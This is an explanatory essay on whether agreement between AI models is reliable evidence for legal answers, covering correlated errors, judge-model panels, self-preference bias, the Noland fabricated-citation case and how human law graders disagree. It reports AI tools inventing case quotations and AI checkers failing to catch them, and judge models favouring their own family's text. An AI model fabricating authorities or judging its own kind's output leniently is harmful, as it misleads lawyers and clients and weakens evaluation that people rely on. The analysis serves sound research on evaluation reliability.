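Agreement is somewhat better evidence on questions with several possible answers, because two wrong models may give different answers. Suppose the two models that are each right 80% of the time have an error correlation of 0.5 and, when both are wrong, give the same answer 60% of the time. An answer they agree on is then right 91% of the time, compared with 86% on yes-or-no questions. If their wrong answers matched only a third of the time, the figure would be 95%.

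Models from the same company matched more often than others, by about 7 percentage points on the larger set of models and 2 points on Helm. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed. Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two, but agreement this close means that models sold under different brand names may be the same model.

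In the Colombian test, models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions. The best single model was right on 90.5%, but the vote beat 11 of the models and was almost ten points above the average for all 15, so voting would help someone who didn't know which model was best. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting doesn't help is therefore too strong. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this doesn't support their claim that the models collectively know the answers. If 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

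Asking the same models again may not expose a shared mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both missed 15 questions and gave the same wrong answer to 10 of those, about twice as many as expected by chance. The overlap between GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 was not statistically significant, and the sample is small. But the models tended to repeat their shared wrong answers across runs, which would have made those answers look settled to a user.

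### The effective number of judges

Some benchmarks and law firms respond to the weaknesses of a single judge model by using a panel. The *effective number of judges* is the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as the panel does:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A panel of k judges counts as k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent judges, where r is the average error correlation between pairs of judges. The formula comes from survey statistics. Averaging k independent judgments divides the variance by k, but correlation multiplies that smaller variance by 1 + (k − 1)r. The panel counts as k independent judges if r is 0 and as only one if r is 1. Two judges with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.33.

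Two studies from 2026 measured the correlation directly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used nine judge models from seven families, with an average correlation of 0.391:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used five open models, each with two styles of instruction, which made ten judges with an average correlation of 0.206:

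10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

Adding similar judges to such a panel soon stops helping, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 2.6 at Kohli's correlation.

The nine judges in Kohli's main test decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8%, and on two further sets of items the best judge beat the panel. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them, but independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Giving more weight to better judges closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges.

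Item difficulty only partly explains these errors. Kohli measured difficulty by how much 100 human annotators disagreed about each item, and it explained only 6.8% of the gap in the main test. However, the items that models find hard may differ from those that people find hard.

Some of the shared errors may be defensible answers. An answer counted as correct in this test if most of the 100 annotators had chosen it, and the sample was chosen to include items that divided them. If nine models all took the minority's view, they would be counted as making the same mistake. The reverse happened in the Thai bar-exam study, where nearly all the judge models shared the majority's reading and a defensible minority view disappeared.

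Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, report a similar ambiguity. They tested Jev, a classifier that assigns a probability to each possible verdict without writing any reasoning, alongside ordinary judge models on tasks such as grading essays and chatbot replies. When Jev was confident and wrong, the judge models gave the same verdict 96% of the time, whereas independent errors would have produced about 50% agreement. Yet on most of the panels with graded scales, Jev and the judge models all marked lower than the human raters, possibly because the raters followed conventions missing from the rubric.

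Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number of judges measures lost information and does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. Cutting a panel with an effective number of 3.5 to three or four judges would therefore still involve some loss.

The results for newer models matter more to someone seeking a second opinion. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were asked to choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their average error correlation was 0.56, higher than among three Gemini models from one company. For two judges that are each right 92% of the time, the formula implies that agreement raises the chance of a correct verdict to about 95%, compared with 99% if their errors were independent.

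A benchmark can go wrong in the same way if it treats each judge's vote as independent evidence. In up to 28% of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues simulated, counting votes this way made one system look significantly better than another, while a test that allowed for shared errors found no significant difference.

### How shared errors distort scores

Kim, Garg and colleagues showed that shared errors also affect benchmarks that use one judge model. They used the judge's own answers as the answer key for other models, so it accepted wrong answers that repeated its mistakes and rejected right answers to questions it had missed.

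Suppose the judge is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with those of two other models. A model that is right 60% of the time will match the judge on 76% of the questions, and one that is right 90% of the time will match it on 86%. Scoring the models by how often they match the judge therefore overrates the weaker one and underrates the stronger one, which shrinks the gap between them from 30 points to 10.

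Kim, Garg and colleagues found that, on both of their large sets of questions, each judge inflated the scores of models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company or family. The judges in this experiment never read the other models' explanations, so attractive writing or a recognisable style can't have caused the inflation. A judge can look biased towards related models just because it makes the same errors they do.

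### Three reasons a second model may agree with a wrong answer

Suppose a model answers the question about the supply contract without noticing clause 14, which requires registered post, and a second model approves the answer. The second model may have made a *shared error*, meaning it would also have missed the clause if it had seen only the contract. It may have been *copying*, meaning it would have noticed the clause by itself but followed the answer after reading it. Or it may have shown *self-preference*, meaning it accepted the flawed answer because a model from its own family wrote it, and would have faulted an equally flawed answer from another family.

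One model may approve another's wrong answer because it copies the answer, makes the same error independently, or prefers text like its own. The user sees the same approval in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Hiding the first answer from the second model prevents copying but doesn't correct a shared error. A judge from another model family may reduce self-preference but can still make the same mistake.

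Copying another model's answer can be as damaging as sharing its errors. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time and err independently when working alone, but the second adopts the first's answer on half the questions after reading it. Both are then right on 72% of the questions and both wrong on 12%, the same as if they had worked separately with an error correlation of 0.5. Showing the second model the first answer therefore removes much of the benefit of consulting a second model. In discussions that Nguyen and colleagues ran, weak models likewise confirmed each other's mistakes.

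Gorbett and colleagues had each model judge fixed claims separately. They note that errors may correlate more when one model judges text that another has written, so their figures may understate the problem for a user who pastes one chatbot's answer into another.

### Evidence for and against self-preference

Self-preference is hard to measure because a model's own answer may be better. Even a preference for its own wrong answers doesn't necessarily show bias, since a judge that can't solve a problem may pick the wrong answer whoever wrote it.

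Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this second explanation by repeating four earlier experiments. In cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's, they measured how strongly the judge preferred its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with an equally bad one from another model and measured again. They counted only the difference between the two results as self-preference.

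Judges often favoured their own wrong answers only slightly more than other models' wrong answers, or even less. On reading-comprehension questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 33.5%, which would suggest substantial bias if it had not favoured other models' wrong answers by 7.6 points more. Across the repeated experiments, the judges' uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the earlier findings were no longer statistically significant.

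Some bias remained after the correction. On a test of general helpfulness, Gemma 2 9B still preferred its own inferior answers by 22.9 points. Among the Qwen 2.5 models on the same test, the three smallest showed no self-preference, while the largest showed 11.9 points. These models are now old, but the result gives no reason to expect the problem to disappear as models improve.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested whether language models favour responses from other models in their family. Judges from four open model families compared pairs of responses, and no judge rated its own text. Measuring how much more a judge favoured its own family than other families mostly captured response quality, so Qwen looked strongly biased and Yi unbiased because Qwen's responses were the best and Yi's the worst. The researchers then compared how different judges rated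 the same family's responses, and found that all four families received extra support from their own judge, averaging 6.7 percentage points. Adding human quality ratings to the analysis did not reduce the effect.

Judges may favor text from their own model family partly because the wording is familiar. Such text was more predictable to the judge, and controlling for predictability reduced the family effect by 61%. This association does not prove that familiarity caused the preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared texts that were about equally predictable to the judge and found mixed results. For the most predictable texts, the self-preference ratio (1 means no self-preference) was 1.48 on a programming test but only 1.03 on a medical test.

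*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found a larger effect with a different measure, judges' rankings of answers to medical questions. Judges placed answers from their own model family an average of 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families placed the same answers. Removing the rubric hardly changed judges' preference for their own answers, which suggests that the rubric's criteria did not cause it. The family average includes judges' rankings of their own answers, so the study can't separate a preference for related models from a preference for the judge's own text.

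These results are compatible with the doubts that Roytburg and colleagues raised. Comparing several judges on the same answer controls for the answer's quality, but not for errors that models in the same family share. If those models share an error about notice periods, a judge from that family will approve an answer containing it for the same reason that the other model wrote it. Shared errors may therefore account for some of the family effect. Both explanations are reasons to avoid choosing a judge from the same family as the model that wrote the answer.

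These experiments mainly used general, programming and medical tasks, so the size of the effect on long legal answers is uncertain.

### *Noland v. Land of the Free*

The best-known legal example of a failed cross-check is *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025), a California Court of Appeal case over unpaid wages and commissions. The plaintiff's lawyer edited the appeal briefs with ChatGPT, ran them through other AI platforms to check for errors, and filed them without reading them. In the opening brief, 21 of the 23 case quotations were fabricated.

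Most of the cited cases were real, so a search for their names would have found them. Noland argued that the trial court should not have considered the owners' second request for judgment without a trial. The brief supported this with a quotation from *Schimmel v. Levin*, a decision that never mentions this kind of judgment. It also attributed the phrase "frivolous litigation tactics" to *Heckert v. MacDonald*, which contains neither "frivolous" nor "tactics". A word search in either decision would have exposed the problem.

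The California Supreme Court had already rejected the argument about the second request in 2005, so no genuine quotation could have made it succeed. The California Court of Appeal cites another court's remark that AI tools are more likely to invent authorities when few or none support what the user wants. If that is right, the same request would make every model more likely to invent authorities. The remark is based on a news article, though, not on a measurement of these tools.

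The opinion shows that the lawyer's checks did not keep the false quotations out of the brief, but it does not show why. Its account of the checks comes from what he told the court at the hearing. It does not record what he asked the tools to do, what output they gave or whether they could open the cited decisions. It lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok together as tools he had relied on. Mixon identifies the last three as the checkers and explains that they received properly formatted citations and had no way to detect fabrication.

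That explanation is plausible, but the court did not go that far. Like ChatGPT, the checkers may have been unable to consult the decisions, or they may have failed to flag the quotations because they were already in the text. The lawyer may have asked only for a check of grammar and style. A tool may have flagged some quotations in a reply he overlooked, or added false quotations while revising the brief.

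The figure of 21 out of 23 doesn't measure how often the checkers failed, because nobody outside the case knows how many false quotations the brief contained before the checks. The tools removed most of them if there were originally 60, but made the brief worse if there were 15.

The opposing lawyers apparently missed the fabrications too. The University of Wisconsin–Madison notes that the court refused to award them their fees, partly because they had not alerted it to the false citations. Even lawyers with every incentive to attack a brief still need to open the cited cases. The court requires lawyers to have "personally read and verified" every citation in a filing. In *Schlichter v. Kennedy* (2025), decided within about two months, another division of the same court, the California Court of Appeal, relied on this decision when it ordered a lawyer to explain why it should not sanction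 him for fabricated authorities.

### Why models share errors and what a user can do

Shared training data is the most obvious explanation for shared errors. Developers train on much of the same public text, so a mistake that is widespread on legal websites can reach many models. Similar training methods may also contribute. The studies show that errors overlap but do not establish how much each cause matters. When Hossain and colleagues trained three small models further with a common form of reinforcement learning, the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153, so that kind of training alone does not explain the high correlation among the strongest models.

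Lack of access to case records is a simpler cause of shared errors, with a clearer remedy. Two models working from memory cannot reliably confirm the wording of a decision, however different their training. If one of them opens the official text, it can check a quotation without relying on what the other has learned. One model that can read the decision is therefore preferable to several that cannot. The source must be genuine, because two models that rely on the same altered copy will both be wrong.

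The user can keep the first answer from influencing the second model's initial reply by giving that model only the question, the facts and the documents in a new conversation. Once it has replied, the user can compare the two answers and ask for a critique of the differences. This takes one extra step and can't remove errors that both models would make alone.

Choosing a model from another family helps less than many users expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models with probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This share ranged from 0.5% to 29% among individual pairs. If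 the model from another family is less accurate, its additional errors can cancel the benefit of making different ones.

Hossain and colleagues found the same tension between independence and accuracy in larger panels. Adding five weaker open models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok, equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, reached 93.3%. Pooling graders also improved agreement with human grades on the German law exams.

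Asking models opposite questions can reveal some of their shared errors without an answer key. For example, a user can ask each model, in separate conversations, whether an emailed notice is valid under the contract and whether it is invalid. A model that says yes to both has contradicted itself. When Gorbett and colleagues tested this on pairs of factual claims, contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted in their written outputs. The check can't detect a model that is consistently wrong. It is also less useful for contested doctrine, where a model may reasonably call both positions arguable.

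The most direct remedy is to measure how reliable two models' agreement is on questions with trusted answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues recommend checking each pair of judge and tested model against known answers, because the distortion differs between pairs. A law firm could collect 100 questions of the kind it usually asks, have lawyers verify the answers against the sources, and put the questions to both models separately.

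Suppose the models agree on 83 of the 100 answers and are right on 74 of those. When they agree, they are right 89% of the time (74 / 83). With so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be from about 81% to 94%, but even this rough estimate is better than assuming that the errors are independent. The firm can also use the nine shared mistakes to decide which topics to check by hand.

The trusted questions must resemble the ones the firm wants help with. Results on settled questions about notice periods would be weak evidence of how the models handle a ruling issued last month, and no evidence of how they handle doctrine that has no right answer. The firm would also have to repeat the test when either company replaces its model.

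## How far lawyers agree, and how to ask for their judgment

A firm that tests models against its lawyers' answers assumes that other competent lawyers would give much the same answers. Most experiments with judge models rely on the same assumption. Researchers have been testing it since the 1960s and have found that one lawyer's grade is a rough measure, while the average of several lawyers' grades is much steadier. Lawyers who compare two answers also reach different results from lawyers who score each answer by itself.

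### One professor and a panel of professors

*The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School* (Klein and Hart, 1968) describes a study in which 16 American law schools put the same one-hour question in their contracts exams. Each school supplied five answers, and every participating professor graded all 80 on a five-point scale. Nagl reports that 17 professors took part and that they had no scoring guide.

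The intraclass correlation for a single professor was 0.58, so 42% of the variation in grades came from the professors' own preferences and mistakes. But the average of all the professors' grades had a reliability of 0.96, so a second panel of similar professors would have produced almost the same averages.

A panel can be reliable when its members are not because their individual quirks partly cancel out. One professor is too harsh on a script and another too generous. Averaging 17 grades keeps the 0.58 that comes from the answers but divides the 0.42 that comes from the graders by 17:

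reliability of the average = 0.58 / (0.58 + 0.42 / 17) ≈ 0.96

The same formula gives the reliability of smaller panels. Most of the gain comes from the first few graders.

| Professors averaged | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

The calculation assumes that the professors' errors are independent. If they all reward the same irrelevant feature, the formula counts that reward as part of the answers' quality. A panel of professors, like a panel of models, can therefore be very reliable and still share an error.

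Klein and Hart's results give some reason for this worry. The professors' average grade correlated 0.56 with the length of the answer and 0.25 with handwriting quality. It also correlated 0.63 with the average grade given by two people without legal training. So readers who knew no law could see part of what the professors agreed on. That part may still have been relevant, since a student who spots more issues will usually write more. *The Nature and Correlates of Law School Essay Grades* (Linn, Klein and Hart, 1970), a follow-up using 79 of these essays, found that high grades went to students who concentrated on the major issues and argued both sides, which are legal skills.

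### Fifteen scripts and 230 grades

A German experiment found a similar spread. In Hufeld's *Jede Korrektur eine andere Note* ("every marking a different grade"), 23 people graded 15 beginners' exam scripts, and each script received 15 or 16 grades. According to Nagl, the graders had a model solution but no scheme for allocating points. The highest and lowest grades for the same script were on average 6.47 points apart on the 18-point German scale. Hufeld estimates that only 42% of a script's grades would fall within one point of their average.

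The 6.47-point gap is between the highest and lowest of 15 or 16 grades, so it overstates how far two typical graders differ. If the grades follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 1.85 points, and two graders picked at random would differ by about two points. The 42% figure is consistent with this estimate. A two-point difference is still enough to turn many narrow passes into fails.

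Such disagreement also occurs outside law. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) had many readers grade the same student papers. More than half of the variation in grades came from random error or the preferences of individual readers.

### Scoring answers and comparing them

All these graders put a number on each answer. An alternative is to show an expert two answers and ask which is better. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods with practising lawyers on 30 tasks from Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms. One task was to revise a clause in a client's favour, and another was to find the weaknesses in an opponent's motion.

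Ranking real answers by quality would have required one of the two methods being tested, so the researchers created answers that were meant to differ in quality. They had Claude Opus 4.6 answer each task at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate", with the same level set for six qualities, including precision, completeness and the handling of ambiguity. A method passes this test if lawyers using it rank the three levels in the intended order.

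Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience took part. Eleven worked at large American firms, and a data company recruited the rest. Each lawyer alternated between two methods. They scored the three answers to one task with a rubric that legal experts had written for that task, then compared the three answers to the next task in pairs, with no ties allowed. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

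| | Rubric scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the intended order after pooling the lawyers (rank correlation) | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Single judgments that favoured the higher level (ties count half) | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The first row makes the difference between the methods look larger than it is for one lawyer. It pools the judgments of about 17 lawyers per task, which magnifies a small individual advantage. If 17 lawyers judge independently and each chooses the better answer 67% of the time, their majority will be right about 93% of the time. At 54% each, the majority will be right only about 64% of the time. Someone who asks a single lawyer to compare two answers should expect that lawyer to choose the better one 67% of the time.

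The lawyers also agreed with each other less than the 0.91 suggests. When two of them compared the same two levels on the same task, they favoured the same level 55.3% of the time. That is about the rate we would expect if each had independently favoured the higher level 66.9% of the time. However, they usually saw different versions of the answers, so some of their disagreement may reflect real differences between those versions.

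Yang and colleagues offer two explanations for the advantage of comparison. People may find it easier to say which of two things is better than to rate one thing alone. Legal work may also have qualities, such as persuasive force and strategic judgment, that experienced lawyers recognise but cannot list in advance, so a rubric leaves them out. The first explanation fits the finding that inexperienced lawyers also benefited from comparison.

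The rubrics may have suited the test badly, and better ones might have narrowed the gap. When answers from two different levels were compared on a single criterion, they received the same points about three-quarters of the time. In a sample of five rubrics, eight in ten criteria addressed the six qualities, but mostly completeness. A rubric that only gives points for mentioning a deadline cannot separate two answers that both mention it, even if only one explains its consequences.

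### The effect of length

The "excellent" answers were typically twice as long as the "intermediate" ones. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the intended order 99.3% of the time, far more often than the lawyers did. Length also makes the results for judge models harder to interpret. All eight models that the researchers tested recovered the order better by comparing answers than by using a rubric, and Claude Opus 4.8 favoured the higher level in 89% of comparisons. That does not necessarily mean it judged legal quality better than the lawyers, because a judge that preferred long answers would score just as well.

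The researchers then reversed the difference in length. They kept each "excellent" answer and generated a new version of the weaker one, this time longer than the "excellent" answer by about as much as the old version had been shorter. Twelve of the lawyers returned and made 300 comparisons. Their preference for the "excellent" answers fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

The paper separates the contribution of length (L) from everything else (Q) by assuming that length helps the longer answer as much as it hurts the shorter one:

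before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. If the answers had been equally long, the lawyers would have preferred the "excellent" one 57% of the time. About two-thirds of its original advantage is associated with length. The estimate is imprecise, and other differences could plausibly account for anywhere from 6% to 57% of the advantage.

The result weakens the case against rubrics. If "excellent" in this experiment partly meant "longer", a method that ignored length would score badly even if it assessed legal quality just as well. The longer answers may have contained more useful analysis, though, so length is not always a distraction.

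Caution is also needed because the instructions raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas a real answer may be thorough but imprecise. After the researchers mixed the levels, GPT-5.4 still did better when comparing answers, but they did not repeat that test with lawyers. The seven lawyers with at least 20 years' experience also favoured the higher level in only 55.7% of comparisons. They may have been less attentive or had good reasons to disagree with the labels.

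### What a preference leaves out

When lawyers only say which of two answers they prefer, they don't identify what is wrong with either, and one answer still ranks higher even if both cite invented cases. Nagl adds that a preference alone cannot satisfy the duty in German exam law to give reasons for a grade, and that an exam script's rank depends on which other scripts it is compared with. Yang and colleagues accept much of this. They note that a rubric lets other people audit each criterion, and they suggest using rubrics to inform comparisons.

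The two methods therefore suit different disputes. A lawyer choosing which of two drafts to work from can compare them. But if a critique alleges that a draft misquotes a decision, the lawyer needs a separate verdict on that objection, because a preference for one draft doesn't show whether the quotation is accurate.

### Sixteen professors and two models

*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) used comparisons to test models against human experts. Sixteen professors from 14 American law schools, all of whom taught contracts from the same casebook, submitted questions like those students ask after class. The researchers chose 40, ten in each of four categories: cases and statutes, general doctrine, hypothetical facts, and policy. One question was whether a promoter who has offered $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race can revoke the offer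 when the swimmers are halfway through.

Each professor answered ten questions written by others. Gemini 2.5 Pro, working without sources, and NotebookLM, a Google tool that could consult the casebook, answered all 40 questions. The researchers told both systems to roughly match the professors' typical length of 50 to 108 words. The professors then made 2,918 comparisons between pairs of anonymous answers, never including their own, and each time chose the answer they would rather give to a student.

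The professors preferred Gemini's answer to a colleague's 75.9% of the time, and NotebookLM's 74.8% of the time. All 16 chose the models' answers more often than not. The best professor's answers won about half of their comparisons with the models' answers, and the weakest professor's won 3%. The models' advantage was similar in all four categories.

The professors could also flag an answer as bad enough to harm a student's learning. On average, they flagged 3.5% of the models' answers and 12.1% of the professors' answers. The rate for individual professors' answers ranged from 1% to almost 40%, so the best professors did at least as well as the models.

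The professors were at a disadvantage because they were asked to spend no more than three minutes on each answer and to avoid research. To check whether unfamiliar topics explained the result, Salinas and colleagues removed the 14 answers (of 153) written by professors who did not teach the subject or had needed to look something up, and little changed. Still, the study compares models with professors answering quickly from memory, so it does not show how models compare with a lawyer's researched opinion.

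### Preference and legal correctness

The professors chose between two answers rather than grading each as right or wrong. They were asked to consider clarity, doctrinal accuracy and usefulness for teaching, and then to follow their overall judgment. One answer won even if both were right or both were wrong, so the choice could reflect correctness only when one was right and the other wrong. The study does not report how often that happened.

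The preferences are still some evidence of accuracy, because the judges taught the subject and a contracts professor who notices a misstated rule will usually pick the other answer. Judges could also flag both answers as harmful, or neither, so the flags record a judgment of each answer on its own. But in trial runs a comparison took about 45 seconds, which is enough time to notice a wrong rule but not to check a doubtful detail.

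The professors who submitted the 40 questions had labelled 24 of them as having a clear answer. Other experts could have marked the replies to those 24 right or wrong, which would have been a more direct test. The models' advantage was about the same on these questions as on the others, which is encouraging but does not show how many of the replies were right.

Salinas and colleagues tested whether style explained the preference. They measured seven features of each answer, including length, readability, structure, confident tone and references to legal sources. Longer answers won more often, while more readable answers and those with more questions and other teaching aids won less often. They then predicted each result from these features alone, and the models won more often than predicted. They conclude that content probably accounts for part of the models' advantage.

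That conclusion is reasonable but hard to confirm. The seven features come from counts of words and sentence patterns, which miss much of what makes prose read well, so unmeasured style may explain part of the remaining advantage. Reversing the difference in length, as in *JudgmentBench*, would be a stronger test than adjusting for it statistically.

The researchers also argue that the professors applied a shared professional standard. When at least two professors compared the same pair of answers, one by Gemini and one by a colleague, they agreed about 65% of the time on hypotheticals and doctrine, 68% on cases and statutes, and 77% on policy. The paper compares these rates with the lowest agreement possible given Gemini's share of wins, but professors choosing independently would usually agree more often than that. Two professors who each picked Gemini 75.9% of the time, regardless of what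 the answers said, would agree on about 63% of pairs (0.759² + 0.241²). By this rough measure, only on policy did the professors agree much more than their general preference for Gemini would explain. Better evidence for a shared standard is that professors were more likely to choose a colleague over a model when the other professors rated that colleague highly.

### Extending the comparison with a judge model

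The professors had time to judge only two systems, so Salinas and colleagues used Meta's Llama-4 Maverick to rank more systems. They first checked it against the professors on 754 pairs of answers. For each professor, they counted how often that professor and Llama each matched the majority verdict of the other professors. Llama matched the majority about as often as the most typical professor did.

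It then judged 42,652 pairs of answers from 11 systems. All 11 systems ranked above the professors' average, with Claude Opus 4.7 first. None was a Meta model, which removes one source of self-preference.

The check supports the broad result better than the exact ranking. Professors usually preferred the models, so a judge that always chose a model over a human would also have matched many majority verdicts. Ranking two new models instead requires telling two good answers apart, which the overall match rate does not measure separately. Salinas and colleagues also express more confidence in the general pattern than in the order of closely ranked systems.

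### Why experts disagree

Two lawyers may give different verdicts on the same answer because one of them missed something, because they apply different standards, or because the legal question is open. How to resolve the conflict depends on the cause. To tell these causes apart, the lawyers need to reach their verdicts independently. Nagl notes that graders are drawn towards a grade they have already seen, so a second lawyer who knows the first one's verdict may copy it, as a second model can.

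An oversight is the easiest cause of disagreement to identify. Suppose one lawyer approves the answer about the supply contract because he did not notice that clause 14 requires registered post. Showing him the clause should change his verdict or at least his reasons. Nagl describes a similar check on American law exams, where a review of the largest differences between a model's grades and the professor's found mistakes by both. The lawyer can also judge the answer again some weeks later. If his verdict changes but nothing else has, at least one of the two verdicts was probably a slip.

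Lawyers who have read everything and agree on the law can still grade an answer differently because they apply different standards. Two lawyers may both think the emailed notice was valid because the supplier acted on it, but one passes the answer for reaching that result and the other fails it for never mentioning clause 14. The three Thai bar examiners disagreed in this way over answers that omitted the decisive provision. According to Nagl, their agreement was 0.36 overall, on a scale that corrects for chance as kappa does, but 0.75 where the grading rule was explicit.

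To test whether lawyers disagree because they apply different standards, a researcher can write the standard down and have them judge again. If their verdicts converge, they had been applying different standards. Nagl reports that in a German mock exam in public law, the spread between graders was 5.25 points without a point scheme and 2.94 points in another group that used one. Strecker, Hähnchen and colleagues, who ran the study, conclude in *KI-Unterstützung und Rohpunkteschemata* ("AI support and point schemes", 2025) that point schemes make grading more objective. But a scheme can also make graders agree on a bad standard, for instance one that gives no points for a defensible route its author did not foresee.

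If the lawyers still disagree after reading the same documents and accepting the same standard, the question may be open. They may differ, for example, on whether the supplier's conduct cured the defective notice. A good sign of an open question is that each lawyer can cite authority and accepts that a competent colleague could take the other view. Even then, both may have missed a binding decision that settles the point, so someone still has to search for one.

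Experts can also say whether a question is open before they see any answer to it, so that a persuasive answer doesn't influence them. The professors in the Stanford study did this when they submitted their 40 questions. They labelled ten as unclear, seven because the legal standard was vague and three because authority was missing or conflicting.

Averaging lawyers' grades is a good way to reduce the effect of individual mistakes, but it can hide the fact that a legal question is unsettled. If five lawyers give an answer 8 points out of 10 and five give it 2, the average is 5, a grade none of them would defend. A client who needs to know the risk of losing in court would learn more from the split than from the average.

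## How an expert should decide a dispute, step by step

Nobody appears to have tested a complete procedure for deciding whether to act on a legal answer or on a critique that conflicts with it. The seven steps below combine methods that researchers and exam boards have mostly tried separately, and an invented dispute shows how each step works.

A hotel group pays a software company to run its booking system. Hackers exploit a flaw that the software company had failed to fix and steal guests' records, which costs the hotel group $1.6 million. New York law governs the contract, which includes a *liability cap*, a limit on what one side can recover from the other. Four provisions matter:

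- Clause 11 requires the software company to keep confidential information, including guest records, secret and not to disclose it.
- Clause 14 caps each side's liability at the fees paid in the previous 12 months, which were $200,000. The cap does not apply to a "disclosure of confidential information".
- Clause 17 requires written notice of any claim within 60 days.
- An amendment signed in 2025 raises the cap to $1 million for failures of data security.

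The hotel group asks a model how much it can recover. The model answers that the group can recover at most $200,000, because theft by hackers is not a disclosure, so the cap applies. It cites *Smith v. Jones* (2019) for the rule that New York courts apply such caps as written. For this example, we assume the case exists.

A second model raises four objections:

1. The 2025 amendment raised the cap to $1 million.
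2. The court decided *Smith v. Jones* in 2018, not 2019.
3. Clause 14 states that the cap "shall not apply to personal data".
4. The theft was a disclosure of confidential information, so no cap applies.

### Step 1: Fix the question and the documents

The expert first writes down the exact question, the governing law, the date as of which the question must be answered, and the relevant documents. Here the question is how much the hotel group can recover today under New York law and the contract as amended in 2025. Otherwise, two models that were given different versions of the contract could give different answers and each be right about its own version.

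The question itself can be at fault. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had specialists review 56 problems from CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, and the specialists found defects in 21. They repaired 19 of these and dropped the other two. One problem asked for an energy without saying which of two common conventions applied, and the two conventions give results that differ by a factor of four. A legal question that leaves out the governing law or the date has the same kind of defect.

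Reference answers can be wrong too. On four other benchmarks, doctoral students in physics examined 250 questions where automatic graders had rejected GPT-5.6 Sol's answers. They blamed the question or the reference answer in 143 cases, the grader in 95 and the model in 12. One reference answer gave a negative number for a ratio that cannot be negative.

The students looked only at rejected answers, so the results don't show how many wrong answers the graders had accepted. The physics problems were also meant to have one right answer, unlike many legal questions. But the lesson still applies when a lawyer compares a model's answer with a firm's standard memo, because the memo may be the one that is wrong or out of date.

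### Step 2: Write down a view before reading either model

The expert then reads the documents and writes a short note on how the question should be answered and why. The expert reads the answer and the critique only after writing this note.

The reason is *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to a number or opinion seen first. UXmatters' *The Anchoring Effect in AI-Assisted Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which participants spun a wheel and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 45% among people whose wheel had shown 65 and 25% among those whose wheel had shown 10, although they knew that the number was random. Moving towards a model's verdict may be reasonable, since the verdict is not random, but an expert who has read it first cannot tell how much of their own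 opinion is independent. For this reason, Nagl recommends that examiners form a view before seeing a model's grade, but adds that nobody has tested whether examiners notice a wrong grade stated confidently.

Anchoring can contribute to *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice. People with this bias may follow wrong advice, or miss a problem because the system did not flag it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of models that look for security flaws in software, summarises the research on people and reports that they over-rely on an AI less when they decide before seeing its recommendation.

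An expert is especially likely to miss a problem when two models disagree, because the expert focuses on the points in dispute. Neither model mentioned clause 17, but the expert's note lists it. The expert checks the calendar and finds that the hotel group has 12 days left to give notice.

The evidence from courts is less worrying. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews studies of judges who use software that estimates a defendant's risk, and finds no sign of over-reliance. The first randomised field trial, with a sample of 1,891, found no effect. But judges have little chance to over-rely on a tool that barely changes their decisions, and a risk score is less persuasive than a page of fluent legal argument. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the strength of automation bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

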